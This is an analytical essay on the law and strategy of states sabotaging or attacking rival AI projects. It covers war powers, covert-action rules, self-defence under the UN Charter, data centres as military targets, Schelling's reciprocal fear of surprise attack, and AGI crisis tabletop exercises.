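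That second part has also become looser. In a December 2025 opinion on the plan to capture Nicolás Maduro, the lawyers thought that even the loss of the whole American strike force would probably not amount to a war in the constitutional sense. They compared this with the more than 40,000 American casualties in Vietnam, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* recounts. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, objects that this narrow focus on harm to American troops would let a president attack almost any weaker country without asking Congress.

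Even the loose version of the test should prevent a president from acting alone to bomb a data centre in China, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons and the lawyers are supposed to consider the risk of escalation. But they could say they expected no retaliation, and nobody outside the executive branch could challenge that forecast in time. A cyberattack would pass the test more easily, since it would put few American troops in immediate danger.

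### Could Congress stop an attack?

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must also withdraw the forces within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorizes the operation.

These deadlines suit a long war better than an attack on an AI project. A missile strike could be over before the report was due, and the 60-day limit would matter only if the fighting continued. A cyberattack might not count as hostilities, because the State Department has used the word since 1975 for exchanges of fire between American and opposing forces.

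The war with Iran showed how hard it is for Congress to stop a president even when there is time. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that on 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution that the House had already passed. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, and the first that both chambers had passed to end hostilities under the 1973 law. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such measures have no legal effect unless they go to the president. The White House said that the vote had no force and that a ceasefire in April had already ended the hostilities. Three days after the vote, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security, American forces carried out what the president called defensive strikes.

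The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Just Security notes that both chambers passed one on Iran in 2020 and Trump vetoed it. On 19 November 2026 the Senate voted 48–51 against another attempt to end the war with Iran. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) quotes a senator's office as calling it the Senate's 15th such vote. Congress had failed to end that war in almost nine months, so it could hardly stop an attack that lasted one night.

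### Sabotage under a covert-action finding

A president who wanted to hide the American role could use the law on covert action. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must find that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding must normally be in writing, but in an emergency the president can decide first and sign the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or an American statute, but the law sets no such limit for international law.

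Spying on a laboratory needs no presidential finding, because the legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The definition also excludes traditional military activities, and Congress has put secret military cyber operations in that category. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that such operations get different oversight even when they closely resemble covert action. The CIA might therefore need a finding to sabotage a laboratory when Cyber Command would not.

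The law sets no expiry date for findings and does not expressly forbid conditional ones, so a president might try to approve sabotage years before a breakthrough. But the president would find it hard to say honestly that an attack was necessary before its target existed. A finding would be better suited to preparation, such as building access to the rival's networks, with a separate decision before any disruption.

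The president must normally tell the intelligence committees before a covert action begins, and must tell them about any "significant undertaking" under an earlier finding. One test of significance is whether a leak would seriously damage diplomatic relations, as it surely would for sabotage of a Chinese laboratory. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes inform Congress afterwards. Members who receive notice can object in private but cannot veto the operation, and secrecy stops them from asking voters or outside experts whether it is wise.

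### How has Congress authorized force in advance?

Existing authorizations do not fit a foreign AI project well. The 2001 authorization covers those who carried out the September 11 attacks or harboured the attackers. Presidents have extended it to groups that did not exist in 2001, but no plausible reading covers a laboratory with no connection to terrorism. Officials in the first Trump administration suggested it might cover Iran, though Trump did not rely on it for the 2025 or 2026 strikes. Neither this authorization nor any public cyber authority names a foreign AI project as a target.

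Congress could pass a new law authorizing force in advance, as it did in 1955. That January, while Chinese forces were attacking islands held by Taiwan's government, Eisenhower asked Congress for permission to defend Taiwan before anyone had attacked the main island. The House approved the Formosa Resolution by 410 votes to 3 and the Senate by 85 to 3. Eisenhower never had to fight under the resolution, which allowed the president to protect Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and related territory in friendly hands against armed attack. It did not specify whether that territory included the islands closest to the Chinese coast.

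The Iraq resolution of October 2002 was much looser. President Bush could use force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" if he determined that diplomacy alone would not protect the United States or enforce UN resolutions. He had to report this determination to Congress within 48 hours of using force, but no one else had to agree with it. Congress voted within two weeks of receiving the mistaken intelligence estimate about Iraq's weapons.

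China has a comparable law, also about Taiwan. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 commits the state to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". China's cabinet and its Central Military Commission decide when to act and then report to the legislature.

| Law | Condition for using force | Who judges it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
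| Formosa Resolution (1955) | An armed attack that threatens Taiwan or related territory | The president | Until the president judged the area secure; Congress repealed it in 1974 |
| Iraq resolution (2002) | Diplomacy alone will not end the threat or enforce UN resolutions | The president | No expiry date; Congress repealed it in 2025 |
| Anti-Secession Law (2005) | Taiwan's secession, major incidents leading to it, or no remaining chance of peaceful unification | The cabinet and the Central Military Commission | Still in force, with no expiry date |

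A rival's AI breakthrough is more like Iraq's weapons than an invasion of Taiwan, because the president would rely on secret intelligence that most members of Congress could not check. A conditional AI authorization would therefore have to settle matters that the Iraq resolution left to the president:

- which event permits an attack, such as fully automated research above a stated scale
- how strong the evidence must be, and who besides the president must confirm it
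- which countries and projects it covers
- whether it permits only temporary disruption, or also the destruction of data centres
- what the attackers must do to protect hospitals, banks and other users of the same computers
- what the rival could do to end the attack
- when the authority expires, and whether the president may act outside it

Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It* offers a model for some of these limits. It forbids attackers from using the operation to change a government or take territory, and requires them to stop once inspectors verify that the threat has gone. Its terms closely resemble the Protective Actions in MIRI's draft treaty.

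### Can "imminent" mean the last chance to act?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and a state can defend itself or an ally against an armed attack if its response is necessary and proportionate. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither could get authorization to attack the other's AI projects. A government would have to rely on self-defence under Article 51 and explain itself to the Council.

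Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most authorities also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but they disagree about what imminent means. The traditional test dates back to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an attack was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

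A response planned beforehand can still meet Webster's test, since soldiers routinely have standing orders to return fire. But an attack on an AI project would usually fail the test. If an intelligence explosion took months, the worried state would have time to deliberate and could try talks or export controls first.

The United States takes a broader view. According to Anderson, it considers the nature of the threat and any pattern of earlier attacks, as well as how soon the next one might come. Some lawyers would also consider whether the state will have another chance to protect itself. In an April 2026 memorandum, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department argues that the "last effective opportunity" to stop a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state has a nuclear weapon.

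This reasoning would appeal to anyone who thought superintelligence could disarm every rival, because defence might be impossible by the time its owner prepared an attack. But a last chance to prevent an attack matters only if an attack is likely. The State Department was writing about Iran, which it accused of decades of attacks and of promising to destroy Israel. Automated research alone is much weaker evidence of hostile intent. Even for Iran, the department put the argument in a footnote and said it was not relying on imminence.

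### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli planes destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said the reactor would help Iraq make nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material over the city. This last-chance argument persuaded very few governments. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. American diplomats said that a state's military capacity to destroy another was not enough to justify defensive force, and the Reagan administration paused deliveries of warplanes to Israel.

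In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, after Israel had begun its own attacks on Iran. The administration said it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel. It stressed that it had used no ground troops, struck only nuclear sites and tried to limit casualties. The G7 had already affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Anderson considers the American strikes relatively uncontroversial in practice. But many international lawyers thought Israel's campaign was unlawful, which would undermine the American claim. One of them, Marko Milanovic, predicted that judges of the International Court of Justice would probably agree, perhaps by 14 to 1.

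The war that began in February 2026 was far larger, and its opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader. The State Department argued that the war continued an armed conflict that had never ended, so the United States did not have to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent. Just Security called this theory "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". Anderson found only two G7-aligned allies, Australia and Canada, that endorsed the campaign. Britain reportedly refused to let American forces use its bases for the initial attack. Russia, China, Turkey and the UN secretary-general condemned the campaign as unlawful.

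The argument the United States made in 2026 would be hard to use to justify attacking a Chinese AI project, because the United States and China have no comparable history of armed conflict. The June 2025 strikes are a closer parallel, since they were limited attacks on technology that might later produce weapons. But they took place during a war between Israel and Iran, and Iran could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation.

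China's stated position is stricter. China said in a 2005 paper on UN reform that Article 51 should "neither be amended nor reinterpreted", and that without Security Council authorization a state may use force only against an armed attack. It also condemned the American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Under this position, neither the United States nor China could lawfully bomb the other's laboratories to prevent superintelligence. China sees no conflict with its Anti-Secession Law, because it treats Taiwan as a domestic matter. These statements show how China would probably condemn an American attack, but they are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they thought the country's survival was at stake.

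### Does a bid for dominance justify force?

Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage proportionate when a rival is bidding for complete power. A good legal argument for this is that self-defence exists so that states can protect themselves, and a rule that made them wait until they were helpless would defeat that purpose. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. If the law is uncertain even about nuclear weapons, a state facing permanent subjugation could argue that it must be allowed to disable a rival's computers.

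Opponents can answer that international law restricts attacks but rarely stops states from becoming powerful. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found no general rule limiting a state's weapons beyond the limits that the state had accepted. The same must be true of research that may never produce a weapon. A rule that allowed force against a potential AI monopoly would also apply to the country in the lead. American companies have the strongest public models, so China and Russia could use the rule to justify attacking the United States.

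The opponents have the better case under current law. The argument from survival depends on uncertain forecasts of whether the project will succeed and what its owner intends to do, and it requires that no peaceful measure would work. The argument would be much stronger against a rival that had announced plans to disarm other countries.

Some supporters of force might accept that an attack was illegal but still defend it as legitimate, an argument familiar from debates about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Just Security discusses this "illegal but legitimate" argument and a separate claim that states have a right to self-preservation. The "illegal but legitimate" argument keeps the ban on force intact and leaves the attacker to justify an exception. The self-preservation claim would weaken the ban itself, because each state would judge whether its own survival was in danger.

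A treaty could change some of these answers. *Article XII* cites Article 51 and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive attacks on superintelligence projects. Its members would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression, although lawyers might dispute whether a member could withdraw that consent before an attack. But a treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter, so it would not legalize an attack on a non-member. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) proposes developing international law for the period when disruptive military technologies are still being built, which current rules on war mostly do not cover.

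### Spying, sabotage and bombing

The legal risk rises with the physical harm.

| Action | Position in international law | Likely American authority |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a laboratory's plans | No general ban on peacetime spying, though hacking may violate sovereignty | Intelligence powers, with no covert-action finding |
| Deleting or corrupting a model | Disputed if nothing physical breaks; it may be unlawful interference | A finding or military cyber authority |
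| Destroying equipment by hacking | A use of force if the damage is comparable to a physical attack | A finding or military cyber authority, with the president probably deciding |
| Bombing a data centre | A use of force | The president's constitutional power or a vote of Congress |

States disagree most about the second row. Britain has said that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while China treats sovereignty there as binding. A state may also respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be unlawful, as long as they stop short of force. But no treaty prohibits automated AI research, so a rival that automates its laboratory has not given other states legal grounds for countermeasures. A treaty banning such research would make it easier to justify sabotage against its members.

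The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of law in cyber conflict, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it damaged Iranian centrifuges, but its experts disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. Under the prevailing view, Iran could respond with force in self-defence only if it was. The United States instead holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence. If China destroyed chips in an American laboratory by hacking, the American position could allow a military response even if nobody was killed. China could use the same reasoning if the United States carried out such an attack first.

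### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Even a state with good grounds for going to war may attack only military objectives. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another in Bahrain was damaged. Iran said the data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). The fighting later spread to other sites, and Egypt Independent counted at least five data centres attacked by Iran and the United States, one of them Iranian.

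Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a military target only if its current or expected future use makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. A building that runs an army's targeting software would meet this test, but one that had trained the software in the past and now served only shoppers would not. If attackers are in doubt, they must generally presume that a building is civilian.

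A laboratory automating its research for commercial purposes would usually be an unlawful target. Its next model might have military uses, but a hypothetical use is not enough. The case would be stronger if the armed forces owned the project or had firm plans to use the model in the war. The project's speed alone would not make its computers a military objective.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Once part of a building has a qualifying military use, the whole building can become a target, but the attacker must still avoid excessive civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to civilian servers inside an inseparable military target. The American and Israeli view is that it does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count this damage and expect attackers to use a more precise method, such as hacking particular servers, where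 feasible. Under either view, attackers must consider harm to people in and near the building.

The American view would also expose American companies to attack. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran. An enemy already fighting the United States could argue that any data centre running such systems was a lawful target, no matter how many civilians relied on it.

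### Would an advance vote improve accountability?

Supporters of standing authority to attack usually argue that Congress would debate the danger calmly, before a president announced that there were only hours left to act. Members could debate what evidence an attack should require, reject some methods and vote on the record. Today a president could bomb a foreign laboratory first and send Congress a legal explanation two days later. A rival would also learn from an open debate which projects the United States considered intolerable.

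But members would be voting on an imagined crisis, which makes it easy to approve broad language and blame the president if things go wrong. Presidents also find new uses for old authorizations. In 2020 the first Trump administration cited the Iraq resolution to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad, almost 17 years after the invasion Congress had debated. An AI authorization could become outdated much faster, because the research that alarmed members when they voted might be routine a year later.

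A narrow authorization would not necessarily restrain the president either. If Congress allowed only temporary cyber disruption, the president could still claim constitutional power to order a missile strike. Congress could expressly forbid attacks outside the authorization. Anderson thinks a clear ban would leave a disobedient president in the weakest legal position and might persuade courts to intervene. But the president could veto a ban that stood alone. Congress would have a better chance of getting the limits signed if it attached them to money or powers the president wanted.

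## Do two rivals ready to strike make each other more likely to strike?

If Chinese leaders learned that an American commander could disrupt their leading laboratory at the first signs of a breakthrough, they might slow their research, or they might disrupt American laboratories first. American officials would know this, so they would also have a reason to act first. Strategists call this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

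### The householder and the burglar

The name comes from Thomas Schelling. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or expects him to shoot, and each guess seems to add a reason to fire. Schelling saw the same problem among business partners who could each run off with the firm's money and who suspect each other of planning to.

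Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of each other's attack could lead two rational people to strike. In his model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once and −0.5 for being surprised. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% on both sides, both still do best by not attacking. Considering the other's fear doesn't change this, because each can see that the other has no good reason to strike.

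With these payoffs the limit is 50%. If one side's chance of an irrational attack is higher than that, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too. Fear between calculating players therefore either leaves their decisions unchanged or makes both attack, rather than building up gradually.

The spiral returns if people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation. The burglar sees that the householder is nervous and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further. Governments can enter the same spiral without being nervous if they rely on a warning system that makes mistakes. Its operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A government that thinks an attack more likely will tell them to act on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and decides to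 act on less evidence too. In Schelling's simplest case, both sides would be better off without a warning system.

Pre-delegation makes a government behave more like this warning system. A head of government who judges each case can act as the calculating player, but a commander with standing orders applies a rule about how much evidence is enough. A frightened government would be tempted to change the rule to require less evidence. Schelling also warned that a person with delegated authority might not reach the decision a president would have reached after consulting others.

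### How likely must a rival's attack be before striking first pays?

Suppose two states must each decide whether to sabotage the other's AI project. If both hold, neither loses anything. A state that strikes alone loses *c*, through retaliation and diplomatic damage. A state that is struck while holding loses *d*, and if both strike, each loses *m*. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will strike. On average, a state loses *pd* if it holds and (1 − *p*)*c* + *pm* if it strikes. As long as *d* is larger than *m*, striking is better when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *d* − *m*).

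If *c* is 20, *d* is 100 and *m* is 60, the threshold is one third. Schelling expressed the same condition as odds, comparing the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly holding back. Here those losses are 20 and 40, so a state should strike only if it thinks the odds of a rival attack are higher than one to two.

| Situation | *c* | *d* | *m* | Strike if the chance of a rival attack exceeds |
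|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33% |
| Being struck becomes worse | 20 | 160 | 60 | 17% |
| The victim is sure to hit back | 60 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both changes together | 60 | 160 | 60 | 38% |
| Sabotage does half as much damage | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50% |

Advance commitments can therefore make an attack more or less likely. If the United States commits to answering any attack on its AI projects, China's *c* rises, and China has to be surer that it is about to be attacked before it strikes. If the United States instead prepares to disrupt Chinese laboratories at the first sign of a breakthrough, China stands to lose more by waiting, so its *d* rises. China would also have reason to raise its estimate of *p*. A single policy could have all of these effects, as in the fourth row, where the threshold is only slightly higher than at the start.

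Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". He assumed that a first strike has the same outcome whether or not the rival was about to attack, which simplifies the formula to *c*/*d*. His example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging, so Soviet leaders would need less evidence of an American attack before launching their own. Missiles on submarines would have the opposite effect, because a surprise attack could not destroy them. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders could respond carefully.

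The first row of the table describes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each state prefers to hold if the other holds and to strike if the other strikes, and both prefer peace to mutual attack. Peace and mutual attack are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* treats the use of nuclear weapons as an assurance game but building them as a different game. In that game, each side does better to build whether or not the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

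Diplomatic reassurance can prevent an attack in an assurance game, because two governments that convince each other of their peaceful intentions have no reason to attack. But it fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because each government would gain by attacking even if it knew that the other would not.

### How fear can multiply a small risk

The threshold treats *p* as fixed, but each side's readiness to strike can affect the other's. Suppose each side has a base chance *a* of striking, because of mistakes or reckless leaders, and each percentage point of risk it sees in its rival raises its own chance of striking by *b* points. If the two sides are alike, *p* = *a* + *bp*, which gives *p* = *a* / (1 − *b*).

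If the base risk is 2% and *b* is 0.5, the risk rises to 3%, then 3.5%, and settles at 4%. If *b* is 0.9, it settles at 20%. If *b* is 1 or more, the risk keeps rising until an attack is certain.

Together, the changes in the two calculations can cause an attack that neither would cause alone. A leader who faced a 20% risk of attack and had a threshold of 33% would not strike. But if being struck had also become worse, as in the second row of the table, the threshold would be 17% and the same leader would strike.

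One calm government can do a lot to stop the spiral. If one side has a *b* of 0.9 and the other doesn't react to its rival's fear at all, the risks settle at 3.8% and 2%. Similarly, Schelling's warning-system model is stable only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than one.

Whether a fixed automatic trigger would make the standoff calmer depends on what the software monitors. Software cannot panic, but if it responds to tighter security or sudden movements of chips, it will respond to the steps a frightened rival would take to protect its laboratories.

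### Why can't the two governments agree to hold?

If a war would leave both sides worse off, they should be able to find a bargain both prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon explained why they might fail even if neither misunderstood the other. One reason he gave was that states cannot always make promises their rivals can rely on.

Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100 points. Whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning it, and each side loses 15 points by fighting, whoever wins. Each state expects to gain 55 points by attacking first, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. If each side lost 25 points by fighting, each would accept 45 and they could make a deal. When the loss is 15, neither state can rely on the other's promise not to attack, because either would gain by breaking it.

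Fearon also argued that a state about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but nobody can make it keep that promise later. The rival may therefore attack while it still has a chance of winning. This argument fits an AI breakthrough better than the burglar example does, because the worried state mainly fears what the other state will be able to do in a year or two.

### Is there any advantage in sabotaging first?

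A gunman shoots first because a dead opponent cannot shoot back. Sabotaging a rival's AI laboratory would not normally prevent retaliation, because the rival's hackers and missiles would still work. If each state could always sabotage the other in return, being struck first would be no worse than mutual sabotage. In the worked example, *d* would then equal *m*, and a state would have nothing to gain by striking first, however much it feared an attack.

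This might not hold, for three reasons. Mutual sabotage leaves the two projects roughly level, but a state that is the only one struck may fall months behind. A state with hidden access to a rival's networks may also want to use it before the rival finds it. And a state could attack the units preparing to sabotage its laboratories. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller notes that the logic of protecting an AI project can extend to preventive attacks of this kind, which risk starting a major war.

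### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which a state might attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

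Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors in their framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI will be extremely powerful may also make those leaders more willing to attack.

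The finding about monopolies suggests another way the spiral could start. A state that is behind might expect the leader to attack its laboratories later to stay ahead. It would then have a reason to strike before the leader's breakthrough, even if it could accept being second. If the leader anticipated this, it would have a reason to strike earlier as well.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games and reaches a gloomier result. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the one-round game each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because the threat of future punishment often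 helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems with the wrong goals.

Root's results depend heavily on the assumption that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, a country gains by sabotaging even a rival that is certain to hold, which amounts to giving *c* a negative value. If sabotaging a nuclear-armed state's laboratory carried a serious risk of war, *c* would be positive and perhaps large, and both countries could reasonably hold. The models are useful for showing what happens if sabotage has little downside, but they are not evidence that this is the case.

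*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race without sabotage. Two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to speed up their AI work and accept less safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. They are more likely to speed up if the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived risk of haste. If the risk seems greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, both countries have the same information and see the same risks, so it cannot represent the mistaken fears that drive Schelling's spiral.

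### Fearon's doubts about an AI first strike

In a 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon questions whether AGI would give a state enough military power to justify an attack on that state's laboratories. Fearon assumes that AGI must obey the laws of physics and cannot control people's minds, and that the state's opponent has nuclear forces designed to survive an attack. To disarm that opponent, the state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand.

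Missile defence faces similar difficulties. Even if AGI produced a near-perfect shield, an opponent could use underwater drones or smuggle small nuclear devices into the country. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, even if it is losing on the battlefield. A state with much better AI would therefore gain little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would have little reason to start a war to prevent the AI advance.

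If Fearon is right, *c* is high for anyone considering bombing a nuclear power's data centres. He still takes the spiral seriously. He thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely and that the greater risk would come from "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war". AGI could add to those fears if it made a first strike look more likely to succeed. The threatened state could protect its nuclear forces better, but that would take time and might involve dangerous changes in how it controls them.

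Two other contributors to the collection give reasons why a state might attack despite Fearon's argument. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Mueller, like Patell and Guest, thinks such a belief could lead to an attack even if it were mistaken. But Mueller also sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it.

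All of this is theory and expert judgement, since no state is known to have attacked another to stop an AI breakthrough. Schelling's model partly supports those who are less worried, because in it modest fears do not build up between leaders who can think clearly and see each other's situation. The spiral is more plausible in a crisis, when leaders can do neither. It is also more plausible if governments have already handed the decision to commanders or software, as Germany's war plans partly did in 1914.

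### Secret orders and declared commitments

If a president secretly authorizes commanders to retaliate for any attack on American AI projects, China will still think *c* is 20 and its threshold is one third. Like the secret Perimeter system, the order would deter nobody, but a commander could mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate against China.

Secrecy has one advantage, since a rival cannot be frightened by an order it does not know about. That advantage may not last, as General Partridge's disclosure of Eisenhower's air-defence authority showed. Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, and an intelligence service that can do that might also learn about plans for an attack. A partial leak could be worse than full secrecy or full disclosure, because Chinese leaders who learned that a commander had permission to attack, but not what limits applied, would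 probably assume the worst.

Publishing the order would only partly solve the problem. Schelling pointed out that one state may be able to see another's warning equipment, but not its instructions about how long to wait for certainty. Pre-delegation consists almost entirely of such instructions. A government could announce a cautious rule and give its commanders a looser one, and its rival might not find out until an attack had begun.

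Schelling therefore suggested that states make changes their rivals could observe, since a state that isn't planning an attack benefits if its enemy can see that. A state could visibly reduce its ability to launch a surprise attack, or a richer state could pay to improve its rival's warning system. He saw President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual inspection from the air as another such measure.

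Covert sabotage adds another danger, because other countries can exploit the suspicion it creates. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a mischievous third party could provoke a war between two others with an untraceable act. If the United States and China each expected the other to secretly sabotage its laboratories, either might blame the other for a third country's attack or even an ordinary technical failure.

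### Would attacks without any rules be worse?

Hendrycks and his coauthors, who proposed MAIM, say that this danger already exists, because a state that fears for its survival may attack a rival's AI project whether or not anyone has written a strategy for it. They therefore compare MAIM with unstructured preemption, which they think would be worse. In unstructured preemption, frightened states attack without agreed limits or warnings, and MAIM's red lines and gradual escalation ladder are meant to prevent that.

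Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases against a state that had broken well-defined safety and security standards, but he wants governments to establish those standards and ways to check compliance first. He says that preemptive strikes arise partly because no such standards exist. MAIM's main red line does not yet have a well-defined standard or a way to check compliance.

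The MAIM proposal is probably right that clear limits are better than none. If China knew that its ordinary AI research was safe, it would have less reason to expect an attack, and *p* would fall. But if China discovered the preparations that Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to make, it would expect both a higher chance of attack and greater damage. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger.

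Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. In the worked example, restraint and assurance lower *p*, while resilience raises the threshold by reducing the damage from sabotage, as in the table's last row. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, partly because it would keep leaders' options open however AI develops, though a rival might misread it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

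The defence of MAIM also assumes that leaders stay in control as they escalate. If both governments pre-delegated their responses, a mild act of sabotage meant to open negotiations could provoke an immediate counterattack from a commander who knew nothing about the talks.

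## What do officials do when they rehearse an AI crisis?

No government is known to have faced a rival's AI breakthrough, but officials have rehearsed similar crises in tabletop exercises, where they discuss an invented emergency and recommend a response. Girven, who works on RAND's series of these exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

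A typical exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They receive a briefing, discuss it and agree on advice for the president. The crisis usually gets worse in a second turn. The format is older than the AI scenarios. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, analysts used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it in 1995 to an imagined cyber conflict with Iran.

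### A Chinese crash programme

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

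Participants first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable, which implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company's claim that it had already reached AGI. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, and to work out whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

Their advice depended heavily on their answer to that second question. Participants who expected a lasting advantage gave more weight to options that might help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

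The participants had all read the same briefing, so these differences came largely from beliefs they brought with them. A pre-delegated order would have to rest on one set of beliefs, even if the president's advisers at the time held another. Officials could reasonably settle a general question beforehand, such as how dangerous a Chinese monopoly on AGI would be. But participants also disagreed about how much time was left to act, and officials could not settle that in advance because it depends on what the rival has built.

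Participants who expected a first-mover advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by "short-circuiting" its usual process. Their job was to advise the president, so they were not asking to hand the decision to a commander. But their belief in a first-mover advantage made them want both stronger action and fewer checks on it. If real officials behave the same way, they will give the least scrutiny to the most dangerous proposals.

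Two Moonshots is an imperfect test of how officials would respond to a rival's breakthrough, because China only announces a goal, while an American company claims success. Under MAIM's reasoning, that claim would have given China grounds to sabotage the United States.

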